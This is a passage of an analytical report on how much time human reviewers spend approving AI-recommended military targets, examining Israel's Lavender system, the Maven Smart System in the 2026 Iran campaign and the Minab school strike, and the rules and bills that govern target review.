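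The description of Lavender as a database is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 obtained. In it, the head of Unit 8200's data science centre, speaking as "Col. Yoav", described a tool that finds dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and chose the threshold, but insisted that people made the final decisions. He may have been describing another tool, because Abraham's account of the lecture does not quote him using the name Lavender. The military acknowledged in November 2023 that it used "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article archived by the AI Incident Database.

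### Evidence since April 2024

The twenty-second claim has become broader as it has been repeated. In the same month, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributed it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, published by the Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber in 2026, summarised a newer +972 investigation and gave twenty seconds as the army's average. Neither version came with new evidence. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify what the unnamed officers had told +972. According to The Conversation, the Guardian's report relied on the same officers, so it does not independently confirm the figure.

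The claim about civilian deaths has better support. GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) summarises a separate investigation based on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 Israeli soldiers and officials. The investigation traced the change to an order given at 1 p.m. on 7 October, which let mid-ranking officers authorise attacks on low-ranking fighters that risked killing up to 20 civilians. That limit matches the higher of the two figures Abraham's sources gave. The summary does not describe how anyone checked the names.

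In September 2026, Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary in which 24 anonymous members of the Israeli military describe how it chose targets. One of them says that twenty civilian deaths became the benchmark for lower ranks. According to GreatReporter, the military acknowledges that commanders used numerical thresholds, but says the number determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive. Jewish News' *New documentary about IDF strikes in Gaza causes anger in Israel* reproduces a statement, based on the film's promotional material, in which the military's spokesman called the allegations false. The Israeli journalist Raviv Drucker, who had seen the whole film, doubted that the directors could have verified such testimony. In The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring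 Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham replies that Guardian editors had access to the raw material. The film adds witnesses, but Abraham found them as he had found the original six, and some of those six may be among them.

The military also argues that intelligence staff often saw only the early stages of planning and mistook a preliminary estimate for the final decision, though the film-makers say that some of their sources took part in final authorisations. The military's argument might apply to B., who said that permission to bomb was "subject to an examination of collateral damage", so his was not the last check. But counting the civilians likely to be near a man does not test whether he is a militant. Someone later in the process would have had to check the target's identity again to catch a wrong identification that B. had passed, and none of the officers described that happening.

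A Washington Post investigation found another check on identity. According to its description in TRT World's *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, soldiers obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with the Lavender database. TRT World belongs to the Turkish state, which is hostile to Israel, but this detail if anything favours the army. It is not clear when the checks began or how many targets went through them. The NZ Herald reports that an analyst vets each recommendation from a different tool, which looks for things like buried rocket launchers in satellite footage, before a senior officer adds it to the target bank. That is close to the procedure the military describes, but the tool identifies places, and Abraham's officers were describing the approval of people as targets.

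Legal scholars have mostly had to rely on these same conflicting accounts. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), a lawyer and a computer scientist, explain in the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* that Lavender uses positive-unlabelled learning, which trains the software on known militants and a large group of people whose status nobody has established. The software therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from, such as a policeman or a militant's brother whose calls look suspicious. That would also make it hard to estimate from the training data alone how many civilians the software marks by mistake, so the army's hand-checked sample matters a great deal.

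### The arithmetic of the list

Checking 37,000 people takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. At the earlier estimate of 5.6 hours of review per shift, 37 reviewers could do the ten-minute checks in a month, and an army fighting a large war could probably have found that many. But proper verification of the kind the officers remembered from earlier wars must have taken much longer than ten minutes. At four hours a person, the list would have needed about 880 reviewers for a month, which makes it easier to see why commanders looked for a way to avoid it.

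If 10 percent of the entries were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. This is not an estimate of deaths. According to Common Dreams (2025), leaked classified Israeli data showed that Israel believed it had killed about 8,900 militants in Gaza by May 2025, less than a quarter of the number on the list at its peak.

The error rate is uncertain too. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that it comes from an internal assessment that nobody has independently audited. If the sample contained 300 people, the true error rate could be about 7 to 13 percent because of sampling error alone, or between 2,400 and 5,000 wrong entries. The rate also depends on the threshold. B. said that on days without enough targets, the army attacked people with lower scores. He also said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly,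 the software began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. If the staff sampled a shorter list with a stricter threshold, the list of 37,000 was probably less than 90 percent accurate.

According to +972, the staff counted an identification as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas. The military's legal test is narrower and requires membership of an armed group or direct participation in the fighting. One source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had used data on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. A checker who shared the team's loose definition would have counted such people as correct identifications.

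B. said that the most common mistake arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, and the army then bombed that person at home. Someone checking whether the named man belonged to Hamas would count the entry as correct, so some of these errors may be additional to the 10 percent.

Checking each target's sex could find few of the 3,700 wrong entries, because the software looked for people who resembled male militants, and the mistakes the officers mentioned were mostly the kind that pick out men. If a tenth of the wrong entries were women, the check would find 370 and leave 3,330, and the share of wrong entries on the approved list would fall only from 10 percent to about 9. Even if half were women, as in the general population, the check would miss 1,850.

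### A short check and an empty one

B.'s twenty-second check could not distinguish a civilian man from a militant man, because both have men's voices. For male targets, its sensitivity (d') was therefore zero at any length, as with the photograph of the inflatable tank. This was a worse fault than its short length, because more time helps a reviewer only when the evidence could expose an error.

If the army had locked the approve button for ten minutes per target, B. would still have listened only for a man's voice, then waited for the remaining nine minutes and forty seconds. The army would have spent 6,170 hours on review instead of 206 and found the same few hundred women marked by mistake.

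Some short checks are useful. Comparing a live photograph with a picture of the intended target might take a few seconds and would catch many cases in which someone else was carrying the phone. It would not help a man whom Lavender had wrongly marked, because his face would match the picture.

A longer minimum could have changed the result if reviewers had also had to read the raw intelligence. If ten minutes with it had given them the d' of 2 and the neutral criterion used in earlier examples, they would have rejected about 3,110 of the 3,700 wrong entries and approved about 590. They would also have rejected about 5,280 of the 33,300 people the army wanted to attack. One of the officers, who defended the use of the list, thought a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time and said the army was willing to accept the margin of error. Commanders who took that view would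 not have welcomed a check that removed 5,280 targets.

Even a d' of 2 may be too high. If the raw intelligence was largely the phone data that Lavender had already used, a reviewer reading it would tend to repeat the software's mistakes. The officers said people in Gaza were constantly changing phones, losing them or lending them to relatives. Human Rights Watch (2024), analysing a different tool that estimates how many civilians remain in an area, warns that locating phones by cell tower is imprecise, and that power cuts and network damage make it less precise. To catch these mistakes, reviewers would have needed evidence from outside the phone records, such as a photograph or a human source.

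Reviewers would also have needed permission to reject targets. According to Abraham's sources, officers were in effect to treat Lavender's decision as an order. They could reject a target if they heard a woman's voice, but apparently not because of a vague doubt about a man's job. A reviewer who came to such a doubt after ten minutes of checking would have had no rule that let him act on it.

A mandatory delay would have reduced the number of approvals even if reviewers had nothing to read while they waited. A reviewer working 5.6 hours a day at ten minutes per person can review about 34 people, so if B. was reviewing sixty a day, his output would have fallen by almost half. That would have spared some civilians and some militants in the same proportion, unless the army assigned more reviewers. This is an argument for limiting volume directly rather than by locking the approval button.

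### Fatigue and policy

The officers' published accounts don't show that fatigue caused these failures. None of the six is quoted on the length of his shifts, his sleep, or whether his checks got worse as the day went on. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, suggests analyst fatigue as one possible cause alongside automation bias and pressure to meet quotas, but this is a guess. B.'s own figures are evidence against time on task as an explanation. Sixty checks at 20 seconds each take twenty minutes, about the length of a single session for a European baggage screener. He presumably had other duties, and officers in the first weeks of that war may well have been exhausted, but they did not give exhaustion as the reason their checks were so cursory.

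The officers described the army's decisions. It tested a sample and accepted the error rate, dropped the requirement to read the intelligence, lowered the threshold for selecting people when targets ran short, and kept asking for more. B. recalled superiors shouting for new targets. Another officer, C., said that when one attack fell through, nobody cared, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". The same rules would have applied to a rested officer and a tired one. The experts +972 consulted for its follow-up also held people responsible, and Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch told the magazine that people decide how an army uses such systems.

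B.'s account shows some sign of automation bias, since he says officers checked more carefully at first and stopped when the machine kept being right. But the army had adopted that trust as its protocol, so warning individual reviewers against complacency would not have helped. After a change of policy, review times in the logs would drop from one day to the next for rested and tired officers alike, instead of declining gradually over each shift.

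B. defended the list by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in his unit had lost someone. He may have been right that grieving analysts would have made worse decisions than software that was wrong one time in ten, but nobody has published the analysts' error rate on the same names. Even if he was right, that would not justify an empty check, because a reviewer who could see the evidence could have caught some of the software's mistakes without replacing the software.

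The army may also have lost the means of identifying its mistakes. According to TRT Haber's summary of the later +972 investigation, the military recorded everyone it killed from Lavender's list as a terrorist. If so, it recorded wrong identifications as successes. Even B., who knew the error rate, would have had nothing like the monthly reviews in English breast screening to show him which of his own approvals were wrong.

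## The Maven Smart System and the 2026 air campaign against Iran

Nobody seems to have published how long American reviewers spent on each target in the air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The many published figures about the campaign's speed count the targets US forces struck, the staff they needed or the hours they saved. For Gaza, at least one officer has given an estimate of twenty seconds per target.

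The software was the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform. Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to speed up warfare with AI, at first by using computers to find people and vehicles in drone video. Google worked on it until more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest. The data company Palantir then took over and built the platform that US forces use now. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

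### From detection to approval

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, compares the Maven Smart System to Google Earth. In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), she described a map covered with white dots, each giving coordinates, elevation and whether the object is friendly or hostile. The software also suggests a weapon for each target. During the Iran war, Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning to the software, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by a serving US Air Force officer.

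Target nominations can start with live video or a database entry, and the two kinds can go wrong in different ways. When the software detects something in live video, its label is a guess. Manson said that practised drone screeners can tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket, a difference that may be only three pixels. Microsoft's early algorithms for Maven could not, so the company cut the categories to two, people and vehicles. The algorithms have since improved, but if a detector labels someone only as a person, the reviewer still has to work out whether that person is a fighter.

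A strike in Syria in October 2019 illustrates the difference between detecting something and knowing what it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi's compound, Maven spotted a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost his right arm. He said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

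The label on a fixed site, such as a headquarters or a barracks, usually comes from an intelligence record that an analyst made, perhaps years earlier. Maven combines that record with other data, drawing on more than 150 inputs, and passes it on. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, places the software between the first intelligence inputs and the later stages of review. The lawyers and commanders who review the target later probably see much of the evidence through Maven, so a mistake in the record reaches all of them in the same form.

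### Claims about speed

The best-known figure comes from the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began in 2020. According to Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*, 20 soldiers using Maven did work that had needed 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison covers only staff numbers, so it does not show what share of their time the 20 soldiers spent checking targets. Some of the other 1,980 people must have spent their time copying data between systems, which no longer needs to be done by hand, but others may have caught mistakes.

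Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, made a larger claim in March 2026. He said that planning about 1,000 targets in 2003 took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, that person was more than a thousand times as productive as the 2003 planners. The gain in the Army's exercises was a hundredfold, so the two figures probably describe different tasks. If the planner worked twelve hours a day for all fourteen days, each target got about five minutes. This is the closest thing to a time per target for the Iran war, but it covers only one person's planning, relies on a claim by the company that sells the software and leaves out any checks that followed.

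Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that with AI, processes that used to take hours or days took seconds. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into a strike on a school in Minab told Bloomberg that before the attack on Iran, much of the work of preparing lists of proposed targets took several minutes instead of hours. If such a list held a thousand entries, nobody could have read them all in that time. But later checks, such as those by lawyers and commanders, were separate, and nobody has said how long they took.

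Manson has put Maven's throughput at 1,000 targets a day, rising to 5,000 with language models. Lyngaas reported that General Michael Kurilla, who led Central Command before Cooper, said his command had built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. Both figures measure capacity, not how many targets a force attacks or how many somebody has carefully checked.

### The pace of the campaign

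Counts of targets nominated, processed, approved and struck are easy to confuse. Software or an analyst nominates a target, staff process it by adding intelligence and a suitable weapon, someone with authority approves it, and an aircraft or missile strikes it. The number can fall at each step, because staff drop some targets and commanders postpone others. Nearly all the published totals for Iran count targets struck, so they leave out the nominations that reviewers rejected, and nobody outside the military can tell what share that was.

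UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* gives a total from US defence officials for the number of targets in the first 96 hours. O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) gives one for the first month. Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) counts strikes instead of targets.

| Period | Reported total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 targets | The Washington Institute |
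| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 targets | UA.News |
| To 31 March, the 32nd day | 11,000 targets | Democracy Now! |
| "One-month mark" | 13,000 targets | O'Connor |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 targets | The Washington Institute |
| Undated, published on 1 July | 13,500 strikes | Hudson |

Most of these figures are consistent. After the first day, the totals imply about 330 targets a day up to the fourth day, 320 a day up to the 32nd and 330 a day up to the 38th. At that rate US forces would have reached 13,000 in the sixth week, so O'Connor's "one-month mark" is probably a loose description of the same total. The 13,500 may be larger because it was counted later or because some targets were struck more than once. Weapon counts also differ from these totals. Ekonomist's *İran'dan BM'ye "Askeri yapay zeka" çağrısı* reports that the Pentagon's chief digital officer told a court in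 June that Maven also used xAI's Grok model and had helped to direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

Pentagon staff were choosing targets for the first day before the war started, and some of the sites had been in intelligence databases for years. Reviewers could in principle have had weeks to review each one, so the opening day does not show that they approved 1,000 new targets in 24 hours. The later pace is better evidence of daily review, since a growing share of targets probably came up during the fighting, but nobody has published how many did.

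By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted", according to O'Connor, who cites Axios. One of the Israeli officers who described Lavender said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it ran short of targets. No such account has come out of the Iran war, but an exhausted list creates the same temptation to accept weaker nominations. Reviewers would then need to be more willing to object than they were at the start of the war.

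### Reviewing 5,000 nominations a day

The table uses Manson's higher figure to estimate how many staff proper review would need. It applies the staffing formula from the discussion of missile and drone crews, with eight-hour shifts and reviewers busy 70% of the time, and counts all 5,000 targets as nominations that need a person's approval.

| Time for each nomination | Reviewers needed a day |
|---|---|
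| Ten minutes, two people checking independently | 298 |
| Ten minutes | 149 |
| Five minutes | 74 |
| One minute | 15 |
| Twenty seconds | 5 |

For one person to spend ten minutes reviewing each nomination, the force would need about 50 reviewers on each of three shifts, or roughly 210 people if everyone worked five days a week. Maven has more than 100,000 users, so the US military could presumably find 210 reviewers, though far fewer than 100,000 will be qualified to judge a target. If the 20 soldiers from the Army's exercises did nothing but review 5,000 nominations a day, they would have about 80 seconds for each.

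The campaign's actual pace was much lower. Reviewing 330 targets a day for ten minutes each takes about ten people. Even if reviewers rejected half of all nominations and so had to review 660 a day, 20 people could have done it. A shortage of reviewers would therefore do little to excuse cursory checks after the first day, though it might better excuse them on the first day if staff had to finish a thousand targets in a hurry.

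### "Accept" and the human decision

An Army artillery targeter who used Maven found himself clicking "accept" on what the software proposed. As in the account of B., the Israeli officer, a person was present at every decision but may have added little to it. The targeter's account does not show that he approved wrong targets. If the software was usually right, a careful reviewer would also have accepted most of its proposals, and only planted errors or a second review could show whether he was checking them carefully.

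The Pentagon says that a human operator is always "in the loop" and that responsibility rests with that operator and the chain of command. Cooper likewise said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). A 2023 directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Lyngaas notes that the directive does not define "appropriate" and that the law, other than making commanders responsible, sets no explicit limit on where in the targeting process AI may be used.

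Most critics accept that a person makes the final decision but object to the conditions in which that person decides. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence and make sure that targets are legitimate. He did not say how long the window is or claim to have watched the reviews, so his statement is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

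### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Early death tolls were higher than later ones. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gave a toll of at least 175 in March, and Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children had died. In September, Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), and O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. The state media figure for children is higher than any of these later totals for all the dead, so it may originally have included adults.

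*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that in March a preliminary US inquiry into the strike pointed to outdated coordinates. Officials directly involved in the full investigation later told Bloomberg that the school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and that the main intelligence database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database.

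The uncorrected entry went into Maven with other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

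AI's role in the mistake remains unsettled. On this account, Maven passed on a wrong classification that was already years old and may have made it look more trustworthy. The officials, who remain anonymous, named over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, and the investigation remains secret. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. If he is right, the reviewers approved a wrong nomination, and it is unclear what information they had when they did so.

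The war has since prompted bills in Congress. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the investigation had been all but complete for several months, but the Pentagon had still not released its results when O'Connor wrote on 26 November. The United Nations mission found that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check whether the building was a military target, and saw reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. Its report is not binding, as Hindustan Times notes in *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

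### Whether a longer review would have caught the error

A minimum review time would probably not have saved the school if the target folder held only the old classification and an old picture. A reviewer with more time would still have seen only evidence for the wrong answer, as with the inflatable tank in the earlier example.

Targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. But by early 2019, seven years before the strike, the walls, entrances and football pitch were already visible in commercial images. The imagery officials used may have been older than reported, or too coarse to show these features. It is also possible that the features were visible and nobody recognised them, in which case a longer review might have helped after all.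 The Pentagon's report could settle what the imagery showed, which is the fact about Minab that bears most directly on minimum review times.

A recent image would have given the reviewer a much better chance of catching the error, since a playground takes only moments to notice. Requiring one for every fixed site would have worked like the rule suggested earlier that reviewers open older imagery or a second video before approving. Software could enforce the requirement by blocking any target whose latest picture was more than, say, six months old. The extra time would have mattered little for the building in Minab, which had been in the same place for years. Delay matters more for targets that can drive away, such as a Russian missile launcher that Ukrainian forces hit 18 minutes after US officers passed on its position.

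Most of the staff whose job was to look for civilians had gone. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that Pentagon teams mapped the civilian presence around targets under a strategy launched in 2022, and that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Bloomberg's sources said the cuts shrank the teams by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and left Central Command with one of its ten staff. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to keep the teams out of planning.

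Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 first-day targets would have taken one reviewer about 30 days, or the original team of ten about three days. If mapping the civilians around a site took an hour, the same ten people would have needed about 18 working days. That was feasible before a war that planners could anticipate, but not for a single reviewer. Officials cited by Bloomberg were unsure whether such a check would have raised questions about the school. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm in general, which is plausible but hard to prove for a single site.

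Haste probably did contribute, but over days rather than seconds. The officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault shortened the time for finalising targets. A smaller list or a later start would have left more time to replace old pictures and search other databases. In this respect, Minab is better evidence for limiting the number of targets than for setting a minimum review time, because the number of targets determines whether anyone has time to look for evidence missing from the folder.

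After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. Some Central Command staff had wrongly assumed that Maven already did roughly this. The function could catch many errors like the one at Minab, since software is good at comparing dates. But reviewers may take the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound, and the function cannot flag a change that no data source has recorded.

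### Finding out whether accuracy improved

Supporters of the system can point to Cooper's statement that US forces achieved their military objectives in under forty days. They can also cite the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who said AI had cut the time for getting threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, which made American crews safer. Neither claim concerns how often reviewers caught wrong nominations. Feldstein told O'Connor that leaders had confused pace and scale with victory, and nine months after the first strikes Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

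Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that error, and the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Such checks would give target reviewers some of the feedback that English mammogram readers get from monthly reviews. Hudson wants the military to go further and require a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm.

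Airwars has made the only attempt so far to compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived. It compared alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, Manson reported, US forces introduced Maven's computer vision there. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version The Intercept published in November.

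| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

The comparison cannot show that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and strikes there had previously required a stricter standard of certainty. Which strikes used AI remains classified, and The Intercept acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". Only about nine strikes in the first period and a little over thirty in the second had reported civilian casualties, so chance alone could produce a difference in rates that large.

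Shabibi concludes, more modestly than the headlines, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, as its backers had hoped it would. The data support this, since a large improvement in accuracy should have reduced deaths per strike unless the looser rules offset it.

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The other 19 extra deaths came from the higher rate per strike. Even if better review had kept that rate from rising, civilian deaths would have more than doubled.

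## Rules and proposals on time, volume and shifts for target approval

The published rules on military targeting specify who approves a strike and which laws bind that person. None of the main ones limits how many targets a person may approve in an hour, how long they may keep working or how quickly they may decide. The proposals made after the Iran war began do not set such limits either, although several would create the records needed for them.

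### Feasible precautions in the law of war

The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. States usually define a feasible precaution as one that is practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations.

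A fixed minimum review time would fit that standard badly. Twenty seconds may be enough to verify a tank that is firing at troops, but it is far too short to verify a man whom software identified as a target.

The standard is harder to apply when the army itself caused the shortage of time. If a commander gives two reviewers 1,000 nominations to finish in a little over eight hours, each has about a minute per nomination, and a reviewer who uses that minute well has probably done everything feasible in that position. But the duty also binds the planners, who might have assigned twenty reviewers. If feasibility depends partly on that staffing choice, the duty already contains something like a queue limit. If it depends only on the reviewer's circumstances, an army can make careful checks infeasible by assigning too few reviewers. The Protocol's wording favours the first reading because it covers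 planners as well as deciders, but a prosecutor would still have to show that more reviewers were available.

The Protocol also requires that a person be presumed a civilian in case of doubt. In signal-detection terms, this is a rule about the response criterion, since a reviewer should need little evidence before objecting. The rule does not help when a reviewer feels no doubt, which is a particular danger after a night without sleep.

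### Directive 3000.09 and the revised US doctrine

Directive 3000.09 governs how the Pentagon develops and fields autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the January 2023 update left the directive's core unchanged. The directive's time limit applies to the weapon, which must finish its engagements within a period and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or get further input from the operator. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not clearly cover a person working through a queue in Maven, because Maven proposes targets but does not fire.

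On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to issue a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, but no public report of a finished update seems to have appeared by late November. He also told the department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). The order makes a new limit on reviewers' pace unlikely.

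Analysts outside the Pentagon have concentrated on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing ones. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the whole AI-enabled process, from sensor feeds to the choice of target, as a weapon system. Under that definition, the directive's reviews would cover software like Maven. However, those reviews take place before a system enters service, while fatigue and haste affect the people reviewing targets once it is in use.

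The Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that anticipates a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary, adds that the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

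Neither account mentions a review time or a cap on volume. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot check the new one.

If reviewers monitored strikes instead of approving them, there might be no approve button for a minimum review time rule to lock. If the software acts unless somebody objects, the rule would have to make the software wait, and that wait would be the reviewer's only chance to stop a wrong strike.

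### The United Nations text

Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Their review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not opened negotiations on a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for one month earlier.

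The experts will presumably start from the elements they agreed on 4 September. An earlier draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), came close to a limit on pace. Under that draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can carry out on its own. This would cap what the weapon does between human decisions, but not how many decisions a person makes. States should also take measures against automation bias, but the draft doesn't specify any.

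The draft's definition of autonomous weapons matters more for target review than its limits do, because it covers weapons that identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. If a person approves each nomination, the system falls outside the definition, so even a twenty-second check could be enough to exempt it from the rules. Lavender and Maven, as the Israeli and US militaries describe them, would both fall outside the definition.

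The September text was not public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on it, but diplomats' speeches give some idea of what changed. In the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. In another United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the new phrase "control and human judgment" but preferred the earlier wording. Türkiye stated that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control, according to the United Nations transcript of its speech.

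Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of human control. The experts agreed on their elements by consensus, and if the next stage works the same way, a single state with that position could block any numerical rule on review time or the number of targets.

### Bills in the US Congress

Several American bills would regulate military AI more closely than the directive does. The Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June, would require a designated human commander to hold ultimate authority over any use of force with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that use AI. According to MeriTalk, the bill would also require records of how people chose targets, new reviews when the AI changes significantly, and protection for staff who report misuse. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require senior approval for certain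 "high-consequence actions".

An approving commander can run out of time even when there are plenty of reviewers. An essay in War on the Rocks divides the first day of the Iran campaign by its thousand strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. Ten reviewers working in parallel would each have over fourteen minutes per strike, but a single commander who had to approve all thousand personally would have 86 seconds for each, or 43 with twelve hours off duty. A commander approving strikes under the HALO Act could be in that position unless the Pentagon designated many such commanders, which a cap on approvals per commander would force it to do.

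In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and include substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Systems would have to let operators supervise, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also collect reports of failures and near misses.

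Kelly's provision would write Directive 3000.09 into law. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer expect this would prevent the new version from removing people from the process. The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, but Kelly voted against it because of its cost and the president's conduct of the war. Congress had evidently not settled the final text by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still called for such rules to be included.

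| Text | Status | Closest thing to a limit on reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with an update overdue | A period within which the weapon must finish |
| UN draft of December 2025 | Superseded in September 2026 | A number of engagements for the weapon |
| HALO Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Records of decisions for later review |
| Senate defence bill | Through committee in June 2026 | Records of target selection, and reports of near misses |
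| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | A bill of July 2026 | Checks against sources other than AI |

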